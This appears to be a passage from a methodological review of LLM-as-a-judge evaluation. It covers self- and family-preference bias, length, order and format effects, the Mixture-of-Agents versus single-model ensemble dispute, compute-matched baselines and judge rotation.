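All four column estimates are positive, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The column estimates for Yi and Qwen are the same. Yi's judge gave its own family almost half of the points, while the other judges gave that family only 42.1%. The row estimates make Yi's judge look fair and Qwen's look by far the most biased, but they have a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley–Terry strengths.

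A column estimate shows that a judge rates models from its own family more favourably than other judges rate them. It doesn't show which judge is right, and the other judges aren't neutral, because each has its own family in the competition. Under the model, a lift of 6.7 points means that the related judge gives about 5 points of extra support and the other judges give an average of 1.7 points less.

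Human labels suggest that the related judges are the ones in error. Two researchers labelled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, and agreed on 266. Among the agreed pairs that Awuni and colleagues could match to all four judges, sharing a family with the judge raised a candidate's odds of support by about 45%. Controlling for the human verdict changed this to 47%, so the related judges were not simply favouring answers that people also preferred. The two researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), so their labels may have missed smaller differences in quality.

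It is less clear how much of the lift is family preference and how much is self-preference. Awuni and colleagues state that no judge assessed its own answers. But they used two sizes of model from each family to judge the same answers and do not say which size wrote them, so one set of judges may have been assessing its own answers. The lift was 6.7 points for the larger judges and 4.6 for the smaller ones.

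### Familiar text and changed outcomes

One possible cause is that judges favour text they can easily predict. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, or piece of text. When Awuni and colleagues had the judges process the opening of each answer, the typical token had a probability of about 0.50 if the answer came from the judge's family and 0.25 if it did not. Controlling for this predictability cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, so that being from the judge's family raised an answer's odds of support by 12% instead of 35%.

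This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Similar training could make a related model's text both predictable and appealing to the judge, without either causing the other. Coefficients in this type of statistical model can also change when a variable is added, even if that variable explains none of the original effect. Awuni and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by varying how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed.

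They also counted how often the make-up of a panel changed the result. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate disagreed with the full four-judge panel on 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Any change of judges alters some close verdicts, so family preference does not explain all of these differences. Removing one family from the four-judge panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using Gemma alone changed 58.3%, but Gemma mostly chose whichever answer came first.

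### When the judge's own answer is wrong

On tasks with an answer key, researchers can check whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They focused on comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct and harmful when it is wrong.

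On the mathematics problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were legitimate, but when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 90 of 100 problems, and on the other 10 it is wrong and the other model is right. If it chooses its own answer on 87 of the 90 and 8 of the 10, then 87 of those 95 choices, or 92%, are legitimate, but its harmful rate is 80%.

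The harmful rate matters more for ensembles, because on tasks like these an ensemble can improve on a strong model only where that model is wrong. If the same model is both baseline and judge, it will usually favour the baseline's answers to those questions, and the comparison will miss much of any real gain.

A judge may prefer its own wrong answer to a better one for reasons unrelated to authorship, since a model that cannot solve a problem will often have trouble recognising the correct solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by having the judge compare the same better answer with its own wrong answer and with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The difference between how strongly the judge supports its own wrong answer and how strongly it supports the other model's is the part that depends on authorship.

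On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54.1% probability of being better, 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though the estimate rests on only 20 problems. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9%, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. In reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the new baseline.

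The new baseline reversed one well-known result. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) had found, partly from experiments with news summaries, that models favoured their own text more when they were better at recognising it. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

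The average of 10.4% probably understates the problem in a typical evaluation, because the remaining preference tended to be largest in large models, which researchers usually choose as judges. On general knowledge questions, it was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 2.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. The method also subtracts some family preference whenever the replacement answer comes from a model related to the judge.

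The part of self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to poor judging can still bias a comparison. A judge that can't detect errors on certain questions will overrate any system that makes errors on them. If related models tend to fail on the same questions, those related to the judge will be overrated most, even if the judge has no preference for their answers.

### Open-ended answers

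Without an answer key, researchers need another measure of quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models, which also acted as judges. Its regression predicts a judge's rating from the human rating and the judge's general leniency, plus one bonus for the judge's own answers and another for those of related models. In the paper's example, a judge's rating rises by 0.8 for each point of the human rating, and the judge adds 0.25 to its own answers. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

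GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than their quality warranted, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The increases were around 0.02, which could reverse a close ranking because average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.

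These estimates depend on the quality of the human ratings. If the judge detects real advantages in a strong model's answers that people miss, the regression attributes the difference to self-preference. The three annotators gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, and chance-corrected agreement was low.

Current models show a larger effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked the eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Comparing rankings of the same answer controls for its quality. The difference was positive for all eight judges, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6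 Sol.

A judge can raise its own answers no higher than first place, so the possible lift in rank is smaller when other judges already rank those answers highly. Claude Opus 5's lift of 0.97 is below the average but close to the maximum possible. The other judges put its answers at an average rank of about 2.0, while it ranked them above 99.4% of the competing answers, for an average rank of 1.04.

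Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They note that this figure mixes self-preference with family preference, because half of the rankings concern the judge's own answer. The two effects can be roughly separated if both published figures are simple averages. Let x be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer and y the number by which it raises its relative's, both measured against judges from other families. Then (x + y)/2 = 1.27. In the earlier comparison, one of the seven other judges was a relative, so x − y/7 = 1.22. Solving these equations gives about 1.4 places for the judge's own answer and 1.2 for its relative's. Replacing a judge with another model from its family would therefore remove little of the bias.

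The study does not yet show whether the judges or their competitors were closer to medical opinion, because the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete. Arena reported in September 2026 that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those same responses. For example, if people preferred a model's responses 40% of the time, the model would prefer them 68% of the time. Self-preference may not explain the whole gap, since judges may also share tastes that people lack or declare fewer ties than people do.

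### Studies that found little or no preference

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. They used pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as nearly equal. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. The results ranged from −22.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +30.7 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

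This comparison runs along the judge's row, and only the equal scores control for differences in candidate strength. If judges in general liked Sonnet's answers less than GPT-5 and Gemini did, Sonnet would also choose them less often and would appear biased against itself. The other 19 judges' treatment of the same answers would show whether this happened.

Two smaller results are harder to explain this way. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a study of how stored user preferences affect answers, used two judges to check whether answers contained critical facts. GPT-5.6 Luna found 62% of the facts in answers by its relative GPT-6 Luna, while the unrelated Qwen3.8 Flash found 82%. GPT-5.6 Luna was the stricter judge for every model, but the gap between the two judges was widest for GPT-6 Luna. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges only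 slightly favoured stories by models from their own family.

Checking for a particular fact depends less on subjective judgement than ranking whole answers does, which may be why GPT-5.6 Luna showed no favouritism. But Ansari and colleagues cite work in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective criteria, so a checklist may not prevent it. The evidence for favouritism is strongest where several judges assess the same open-ended answers, as in the experiments by Awuni and colleagues and by Ansari and colleagues. The size of the preference varies too much between judges for a single correction to suit them all.

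### Preference leakage

Models can also be related through their training data. Developers often train one model on text generated by another, and the new model may pick up the other's tendencies. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a candidate because the candidate was trained partly on the judge's outputs. Awuni and colleagues treat this as separate from family preference because it arises during training and can link models from different families.

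Suppose an ensemble consists of three small models from different companies, each trained partly on answers from GPT models, and a GPT judge compares it with a baseline that had no such training. No member of the ensemble belongs to the judge's family, so checking family names would not reveal a problem. But if the judge favours text that resembles its own, every ensemble answer may benefit. In the formula for the shift in win rate, E would be 1 and B would be 0.

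Developers rarely publish enough about their training data to rule out a hidden link between a judge and a model it evaluates. If the judge's token probabilities are available, researchers can check whether it assigns a supposedly unrelated model's answers probabilities as high as those it assigns to answers from its own family. That would be a warning sign, though some text is predictable to every model. Researchers can also compare the judge's scores with other judges' scores for the same answers, which can reveal that it favours a model more than they do, even when the cause is unknown.

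### Remedies

Hiding the models' names is easy but does little to stop judges favouring their own answers. Ansari and colleagues had all eight judges rank answers to the same 200 questions with and without names. The average lift judges gave their own answers was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges evidently didn't need the names to favour their own answers, and features such as style or formatting are a more likely cause.

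Changing how the judge reaches its verdict has had inconsistent results. Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning against their stricter baseline and found that it helped in some cases, but self-preference increased in Qwen models. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and decided the winner by majority vote. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average. In the medical study, removing the list of criteria made almost no difference; the lift was 1.26 places without it.

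Excluding a judge related to the model being scored removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but may introduce another. In the table of support values, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, and the other three judges gave them an average of 0.544. The average across all four judges is 0.563. The average without the Qwen judge is not necessarily fairer, because the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges each had related models competing against Qwen. A judge unrelated to any of the models being compared is better. This is usually possible when comparing one ensemble with one baseline, but harder on a leaderboard that includes every major developer.

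If people have rated some of the answers, researchers can estimate how much each judge overrates answers from itself and related models, and subtract that amount from its later ratings of them, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose. They found that self-preference varied between tasks and aspects of quality, so the estimate applies only to similar answers.

Having every judge assess every candidate makes it possible to measure the preference as well as reduce it. For a selection ensemble, evaluators can record which model wrote each chosen answer and compare how related and unrelated judges rate the same answers. Suppose the related judge gives the ensemble a win rate of 0.70 and an unrelated judge gives it 0.62 when the chosen answer came from the related judge's family. When the answer came from another family, they give 0.60 and 0.57. The related judge is 3 points more generous to the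 ensemble in general, so the estimated family preference is the remaining 5 points of the 8-point gap. Both groups must exclude the baseline and the unrelated judge's relatives, or their effects will enter the estimate.

A synthesis ensemble needs an additional check because the same model writes every final answer. Researchers can have models from different families write final answers from the same candidates, then check whether each judge gives a higher win rate when the writer is from that judge's family.

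## Length, format, order and budget as alternative explanations

Even an unrelated judge that took no part in choosing the ensemble's answers can give a misleading result if the ensemble and the baseline differ in something besides the method. The model that writes a synthesised answer may write more than the baseline, or use more headings and lists. The evaluator may show the judge the ensemble's answer first. An ensemble also makes several model calls per prompt while the baseline usually makes one, so the extra computation may explain a better result.

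### Length

Zheng and colleagues used the term verbosity bias for a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. It beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise. An ensemble whose final model tends towards detail could therefore gain 14 points over an even 50% win rate without any benefit from combining models.

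Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

P(system beats baseline) = logistic(M + φ·tanh(d/σ) + I),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. M is the system's general advantage over the baseline, and I adjusts for how hard the prompt is for the baseline. The middle term is for length. In it, d is how much longer the system's answer is, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the strength of the link between length and winning. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets d to zero for every prompt, recalculates the probabilities and averages them.

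For example, suppose M = 0.2, φ = 0.8 and I = 0, and the system's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.81), or 0.69. Setting the length difference to zero lowers that chance to logistic(0.2), or 0.55.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

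The correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, which Dubois and colleagues list as a simplifying assumption. It can remove credit for real quality. Suppose that on half of the prompts an ensemble finds a useful point that the baseline missed, writes a longer answer and wins 80% of the time. On the other half, its answers match the baseline's in length and it wins 50%. The raw win rate is 65%, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to length and gives a corrected win rate of about 50%. That would be right if the extra text were padding that the judge liked, but the regression can't distinguish the two cases because the lengths and verdicts could be identical in both.

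The regression can also make the opposite error and leave the win rate too high. If an ensemble's answers are always longer by a similar amount, the data contain no equal-length comparisons from which to estimate the effect of length. Because the regression includes a small penalty on φ, it then tends to attribute the advantage to M. Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to prevent a form of cheating. They had cut a GPT-4 model's weaker answers to a few characters, which raised its win rate from a raw 3.7% to a length-controlled 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. The penalty reduced this to 12.2%.

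Judges have also changed since 2024. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded answers and checked whether seven judges changed their verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five judges from 2026 penalised it. With a judge that penalises padding, φ can be negative. Setting the length difference to zero would then raise a padded ensemble's win rate, even though readers may dislike padding as much as the judge does. Publishing average lengths and the win rates with and without the correction lets readers see how much the result depends on it.

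### Format and tone

The same regression can include other features, such as whether an answer contains a list, but it has the same weakness if format is related to quality. Remeli and Hardt studied this in *Correct Looks Better*, using questions with known answers. In about 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and in these pairs judges relied on superficial cues. Repetitive text, for example, lowered an answer's chance of being preferred from 0.81 to 0.29. The effect disappeared when only one answer was correct. Yet rankings based only on pairs that correctness could not decide still had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the accuracy rankings, compared with about 0.8 for all pairs. The more accurate models evidently also tended to write answers that looked better.

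In an ensemble of strong models, both answers may be right in most comparisons, so a change of style alone could produce a small gain. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 judges were still sensitive to emotional tone and often rated a good answer less favourably when an invented citation was added. Penalising the citations may be sound judgement, since some were implausible.

### Order

Position bias can create an advantage or hide one. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 40% of comparisons and prefers the ensemble in 70% of the rest. If the ensemble always comes first, its win rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82. If it always comes second, its win rate is 0.42. Showing each order equally often stops the bias from favouring either system, but the resulting win rate of 0.62 is still closer to parity than the 0.70 expected without position bias.

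Position bias is now small in many leading models. Lukassen and colleagues measured how often swapping the order of the answers changed a judge's verdict, then subtracted how often the verdict changed when they resent the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for the 2026 judges, but more than 20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. *Reliability without Validity* reports a similar range among its 21 judges, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose the two positions almost equally often, to Qwen 3 8B, which chose one of them about 69% of the time.

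The direction of position bias also varies. Most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 favoured the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries for which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on their order. The model chose the second position both times for 794 of these pairs and the first position both times for one.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, point out that most earlier tests of judges used answers of only a few hundred tokens. On research reports, stories and other texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens, they found that judges' agreement with experts varied widely between kinds of text. A judge of ensemble-written reports therefore needs an order check on texts of that length, even if it did well on short answers.

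In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put 29 questions to two small OpenAI judges 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 72% of questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 59%. Yagubyan interprets the 72% as a bias towards the first position, but acknowledges that the judge may have been favouring its own work, because answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini. The paper also describes the order as randomised while defining A as the answer shown first, so the size of any position effect is unclear.

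### What ties hide

Zheng and colleagues counted reversed verdicts as ties, which in the example above gives 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.62, the same as balancing the order. Under this rule, a tie may mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge reacted to their position.

Reversed verdicts can still contain information. If a judge gives the ensemble a 90% chance of being better when its answer comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, which favours the ensemble. The verdicts alone are a win and a loss, which the rule counts as a tie. Lukassen and colleagues recommend averaging the probabilities for judges that return them instead of text. For the eight such judges they tested, averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

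Discarding reversed verdicts is riskier. It would give the correct 0.70 in the example, but only because the judge there ignores quality equally often on easy and hard pairs. Real judges reverse their verdicts more often in close comparisons. When Lukassen and colleagues added irrelevant cues, these probability-based judges changed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%, excluding two unusually disruptive cues. Dropping the changed verdicts would leave mostly clear wins and losses, and exaggerate the leading side's advantage.

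Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates a position effect for each judge, and its results remained stable when only 5% of comparisons had a swapped copy. Having judges debate is less promising. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave the same verdict in both orders 77.2% of the time when judging alone, but 69.6% after a round of debate with another copy of itself.

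### Mixing models or sampling one

The dispute over Mixture-of-Agents shows how these differences can determine a conclusion. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six open models answer each prompt, then read all of the answers and write new ones. Qwen1.5-110B wrote the final answer from those. On AlpacaEval, with a GPT-4 judge, this three-layer system had a length-controlled win rate of 65.1% against the reference model, compared with 51.3% for its best member, WizardLM.

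That comparison controlled for length but not for computation, because the ensemble made 13 model calls and WizardLM made one. The ensemble's lead also depended on the length correction, since its raw win rate was 59.8%, below the 62.3% of WizardLM, one of its own members. When GPT-4o wrote the final answer instead, the raw win rate rose to 78.7%, but the length-controlled rate was almost unchanged at 65.7%.

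Wang and colleagues also ran a better-matched test in which Qwen1.5-110B combined either one answer from each of six models or six samples from one model. The mixture scored 61.3% and the single model 56.7%. They didn't name the single model, but Qwen1.5-110B also scored 56.7% in a separate table that compares the models as sources of candidate answers. WizardLM scored 63.8% in that table, higher than the mixture.

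In their main experiment, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*) replaced the six models with six samples from one model, WizardLM, and kept the same benchmark, judge and final writer. They called this single-model version Self-MoA.

| Comparison on AlpacaEval | Model calls, mixed and single | Mixed models | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: three layers against one WizardLM answer | 13 and 1 | 65.1 | 51.3 |
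| Wang and colleagues: two layers against samples apparently from Qwen1.5-110B | 7 and 7 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| Li and colleagues: two layers against WizardLM samples | 7 and 7 | 59.1 | 65.7 |
| Li and colleagues: three layers against WizardLM samples | 13 and 7 | 65.4 | 65.7 |

The two papers' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, samples from WizardLM beat the two-layer mixture, by 2.5 points in the first paper and 6.6 in the second. The margins differ partly because Li and colleagues report a lower score for the mixture. Their winning system also used two models, since Qwen wrote the final answers from WizardLM's samples. The result is therefore stronger evidence for taking all the candidates from the strongest model than for using one model throughout.

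Li and colleagues chose WizardLM because it had done best on AlpacaEval, and they describe no separate data for the choice. Its lead probably wasn't luck, since it beat the next model by 9.2 points. But the same GPT-4 judge both ranked WizardLM first and scored the result, so any bias toward its style would affect both the choice of model and the final score. Their main table gives only length-controlled win rates, which matters because WizardLM's raw win rate is 11 points higher than its length-controlled one.

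Tests with answer keys don't need a judge. Li and colleagues took three small models that were each best at one of general knowledge, code or mathematics, and had the same model write every final answer. On each task, samples from the best model for that task beat all 13 mixtures, leading the best mixture by 0.11, 3.75 and 0.80 points. Choosing the model this way requires knowing the type of question in advance. When one model had to supply the candidates for all three tasks, its average was 59.69%, and two of the 13 mixtures did slightly better, at 59.86% and 60.04%. Taking the best of 13 results favours the mixtures, so these leads are weak evidence for mixing.

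Another of their tests shows how much the comparison between mixed and single-model ensembles can depend on which single model is chosen. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B scored 66.40% and 66.16% on the general knowledge questions, a difference of about seven questions in 3,000. Combining six Llama samples gave 71.27%, three from each model gave 70.73%, and six Qwen samples gave 69.01%. Mixing therefore did worse than using only Llama but better than using only Qwen, and a different set of questions could easily have made Qwen look like the stronger model.

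Maryanskyy and colleagues attribute the dispute to synthesis and incorrectly state that neither paper varied the method of combination. As an alternative to synthesis, Wang and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B pick one of the candidates, and Li and colleagues had it pick the most consistent one. Selection did worse than synthesis in both papers, whereas Maryanskyy and colleagues found the reverse. In Li and colleagues' paper, WizardLM samples also beat the mixture under selection, by 60.2% to 53.8%.

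### Later tests of computation

More recent studies examine whether extra computation explains the gains of multi-model and multi-step systems. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single models with five multi-agent designs, including an ensemble, using equal numbers of reasoning tokens. Across three model families, the single models did as well or better, except when they had trouble using the information in a long prompt. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Mixture-of-Agents system built entirely from gpt-oss-120b averaged 77.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 74.2% for the plain model. Prompting the model to reason step by step gave 76.1%, so more than half of the gain was available without an ensemble.

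A system's lead can shrink or grow when the baseline is given a matching token budget. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) presents Dolores, a system that runs many lines of reasoning, and compares it with the strongest baseline, which is run enough times to use at least as many tokens and then takes a majority vote. On one benchmark, three runs raised the baseline from 0.313 to 0.337 and cut Dolores's lead from 0.033 to 0.009. On another, ten runs lowered the baseline from 0.266 to 0.247, and the lead grew. The second result may partly reflect a poor use of the tokens, since a majority vote is only one way to use them.

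### A fair baseline

A test of whether mixing models helps should compare the mixed ensemble with an ensemble built from its strongest member alone. The evaluator draws as many samples from that model as the mixed ensemble has candidates and passes them to the same selector or final writer. Using the same writer also removes much of the difference in length and format. The two ensembles should also use similar numbers of tokens, because the number of calls is only a rough measure of the budget when some models write or reason at much greater length than others.

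The evaluator should choose the strongest member using prompts that are not in the final test. If six equally good models have independent errors of about 1.5 points in their measured scores, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Using that score as the baseline would make the ensemble look worse than it is. Trying several mixtures on the test prompts and reporting the best one would make the ensemble look better than it is. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compares ensembles by their best round, but one of its single-model ensembles ran for five rounds and the mixed one for eight, so the mixed ensemble had more chances at a high score.

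A single call to a different model can still be the right baseline for someone deciding what to buy. Wang and colleagues report that a cheaper version of their ensemble cost about as much as GPT-4o and had a length-controlled win rate of 59.3%, against GPT-4o's 57.5%. At those prices, a buyer has reason to consider the ensemble whether its advantage came from mixing models or from making more calls.

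## Whether the conclusion holds with another judge or other prompts

Even with independent judges, balanced orders and a fair baseline, the result of a comparison can depend on the researcher's choice of judge and prompts. The judge is one of dozens of suitable models, and the prompts are a tiny part of what people ask. To claim that an ensemble gives better answers in general, a researcher has to treat both as samples from larger populations. External validity then depends on whether other judges or prompts from those populations would give the same result.

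Three judges are too few to learn much from about judges in general, as a rough calculation shows. It treats the three judges used by Maryanskyy and colleagues as a random draw from all possible judges, although nobody chooses judges that way. The main ensemble's three win rates had a mean of 0.770 and a standard deviation of 0.182, so the standard error of the mean would be 0.182/√3 = 0.105. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from 0.32 to above 1, where it is capped at the maximum of 1. The published interval of 0.768 to 0.851 is much narrower because it treats the three judges as the only ones of interest.

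### A preregistered change of judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured the effect of changing the judge while keeping the answers the same. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 33 pairs drawn from nine systems. Each comparison included the vote of the user who had asked the question. Five judges from three companies assessed every comparison in both orders.

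Before requesting these verdicts, Han and Kim registered four hypotheses. They expected judges to disagree with many individual votes but still rank the systems much as voters did. They expected a conclusion to match the human one more often if judges from two companies both reached it. They also predicted that a stable result would take at most twice as many verdicts from a judge as votes from humans, and that judges would disagree with the same votes more often than by chance.

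They departed from the plan twice and disclosed both changes. They dropped a planned sixth judge, an open-weight model, for logistical reasons after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They also changed how the majority vote handled ties and missing verdicts, which affected none of the hypotheses.

The last two columns of the table cover the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a significant difference.

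| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Significant conclusions | Conclusions matching the human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of all five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 21 | 20 |

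The nine systems form 36 pairs. Flash-Lite and Haiku each ordered two pairs opposite to the voters, Sonnet and Opus each ordered six that way, and Luna fifteen. The median tau was 0.67, below the registered threshold of 0.8, so the prediction of stable rankings failed. The missing sixth judge could not have changed this result, because even perfect agreement with the voters would have raised the median only to 0.78.

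With so few systems, tau can't show whether a judge's errors are systematic. Every judge's tau was within the range that random errors could produce at that judge's rate of disagreement. But the judges had consistent leanings. In comparisons with other companies' systems, Luna scored Anthropic's systems about 0.25 higher than voters did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim could not tell whether this caused its poor agreement. It can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well. Haiku and Flash-Lite match the preferences of Arena's voters more closely than Opus does, but Opus may give more weight to correctness, so the results don't show that the other two are better judges.

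### What a second judge's agreement is worth

Researchers without human labels often repeat a comparison using a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this practice with three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the human conclusion, compared with 90% of the conclusions that two judges shared. This supported the hypothesis that shared conclusions are more reliable, but the whole gain of 10 percentage points came from filtering out Luna's mistakes.

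Haiku and Flash-Lite were right about the same 22 pairs and wrong about the same one, so checking one against the other caught no errors. When Luna was one of the two judges, they agreed on a significant conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs, and seven of the eight were right. Someone who started with Haiku and added Luna as a check would have lost 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept its one wrong one. Comparing two judges can expose a bad one, but their agreement doesn't show that a conclusion is right, because a researcher without human votes can't tell whether both judges are good or share a mistake.

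More verdicts from the same judge would not have helped much either. For 22 of the 23 pairs, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the human direction reliably, while eight pairs needed at least 50 human votes. Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts, while Opus failed on eight and Sonnet on six. The prediction about sample size held for every judge except Luna, but only as a median across pairs.

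The three low-cost judges all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of the comparisons where none of them declared a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. This looks like strong evidence of shared judge error, but noise in the votes could produce it too. Suppose voters choose the worse answer in 25% of comparisons, and each judge makes independent errors in 15%. A judge then disagrees with the vote in

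0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 32.5%

of comparisons. Independence would predict that all three disagree in 0.325³, or 3.4%. They actually do so in

0.25 × 0.85³ + 0.75 × 0.15³ = 15.6%,

almost exactly the observed rate, although the judges in this example share no errors at all. Each time a voter chooses the worse answer, three competent judges will usually disagree together.

Shared bias could also produce the numbers in the example. Han and Kim think noisy votes contribute substantially, because individual voters' mistakes average out in conclusions about a pair of systems, and the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion of that kind. Collecting several votes on each comparison would help distinguish noisy votes from shared bias.

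### Judge variance and rotation

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the judge from other sources of variation. Five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times each, then scored all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. Three different models came first, depending on the judge.

Their statistical model adds four effects to each system's average score: the prompt, the particular answer, the judge's leniency and a residual. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variances of these effects were 0.634, 0.076, 0.339 and 0.564. If one judge scores one answer to each of 80 prompts, the variance of the average score is

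(0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564)/80 + 0.339 = 0.016 + 0.339 = 0.355.

The judge accounts for 95% of this variance and for more than 94% with each of the other models. Adding prompts reduces only the 0.016.

That share exaggerates the problem for a comparison, because a lenient judge raises both systems' scores. In the published averages, four of the judges scored Gemini 3 Flash above GPT-5.2 by 0.11 to 0.19 points, while GPT-5.2, the fifth judge, scored its own answers 0.47 points above Gemini's. The variance of these five differences is about 0.06, far less than the 0.34 for a single system's score. But Gemini's average lead was only 0.03 points, so the remaining variance between judges was enough to change the winner.

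Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges. The evaluator shuffles the prompts and assigns judges to them in turn, so with 300 prompts and three judges, each judge handles 100. This takes no more judge calls than using one judge and gives each judge's leniency equal weight. When systems are scored separately, the same judge should score both answers to a prompt.

They tested the scheme by repeatedly drawing small evaluations from the full data and checking whether the top model matched the full panel's choice. With five judge calls per prompt, the top model differed from the panel's choice 51% of the time with a single judge, 33% with a randomly chosen judge for each answer, 27% when all five judges scored the same answer, and 20% when the judges rotated over five different answers. With 50 calls per prompt, it differed only 0.2% of the time with rotation, but still about half the time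 with a single judge.

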